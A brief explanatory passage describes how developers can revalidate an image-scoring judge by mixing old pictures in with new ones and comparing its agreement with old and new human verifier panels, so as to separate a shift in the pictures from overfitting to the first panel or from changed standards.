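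When developers revalidate an image judge, they can mix a random sample of the old pictures in with the new ones, without telling the new verifiers which are which. If the judge agrees with the new panel on the old pictures as well as it did with the first panel, but agrees less on the new pictures, the change in pictures is the likely cause and the exemplars may need replacing. If agreement is lower on the old pictures too, either the judge was fitted to the first panel's tastes or standards have changed. To find out which, developers can ask some of the original verifiers to rate the old pictures again. If their new ratings match their earlier ones, apart from the usual noise, their standards probably haven't changed, and it is more likely that the judge was fitted to the first panel.
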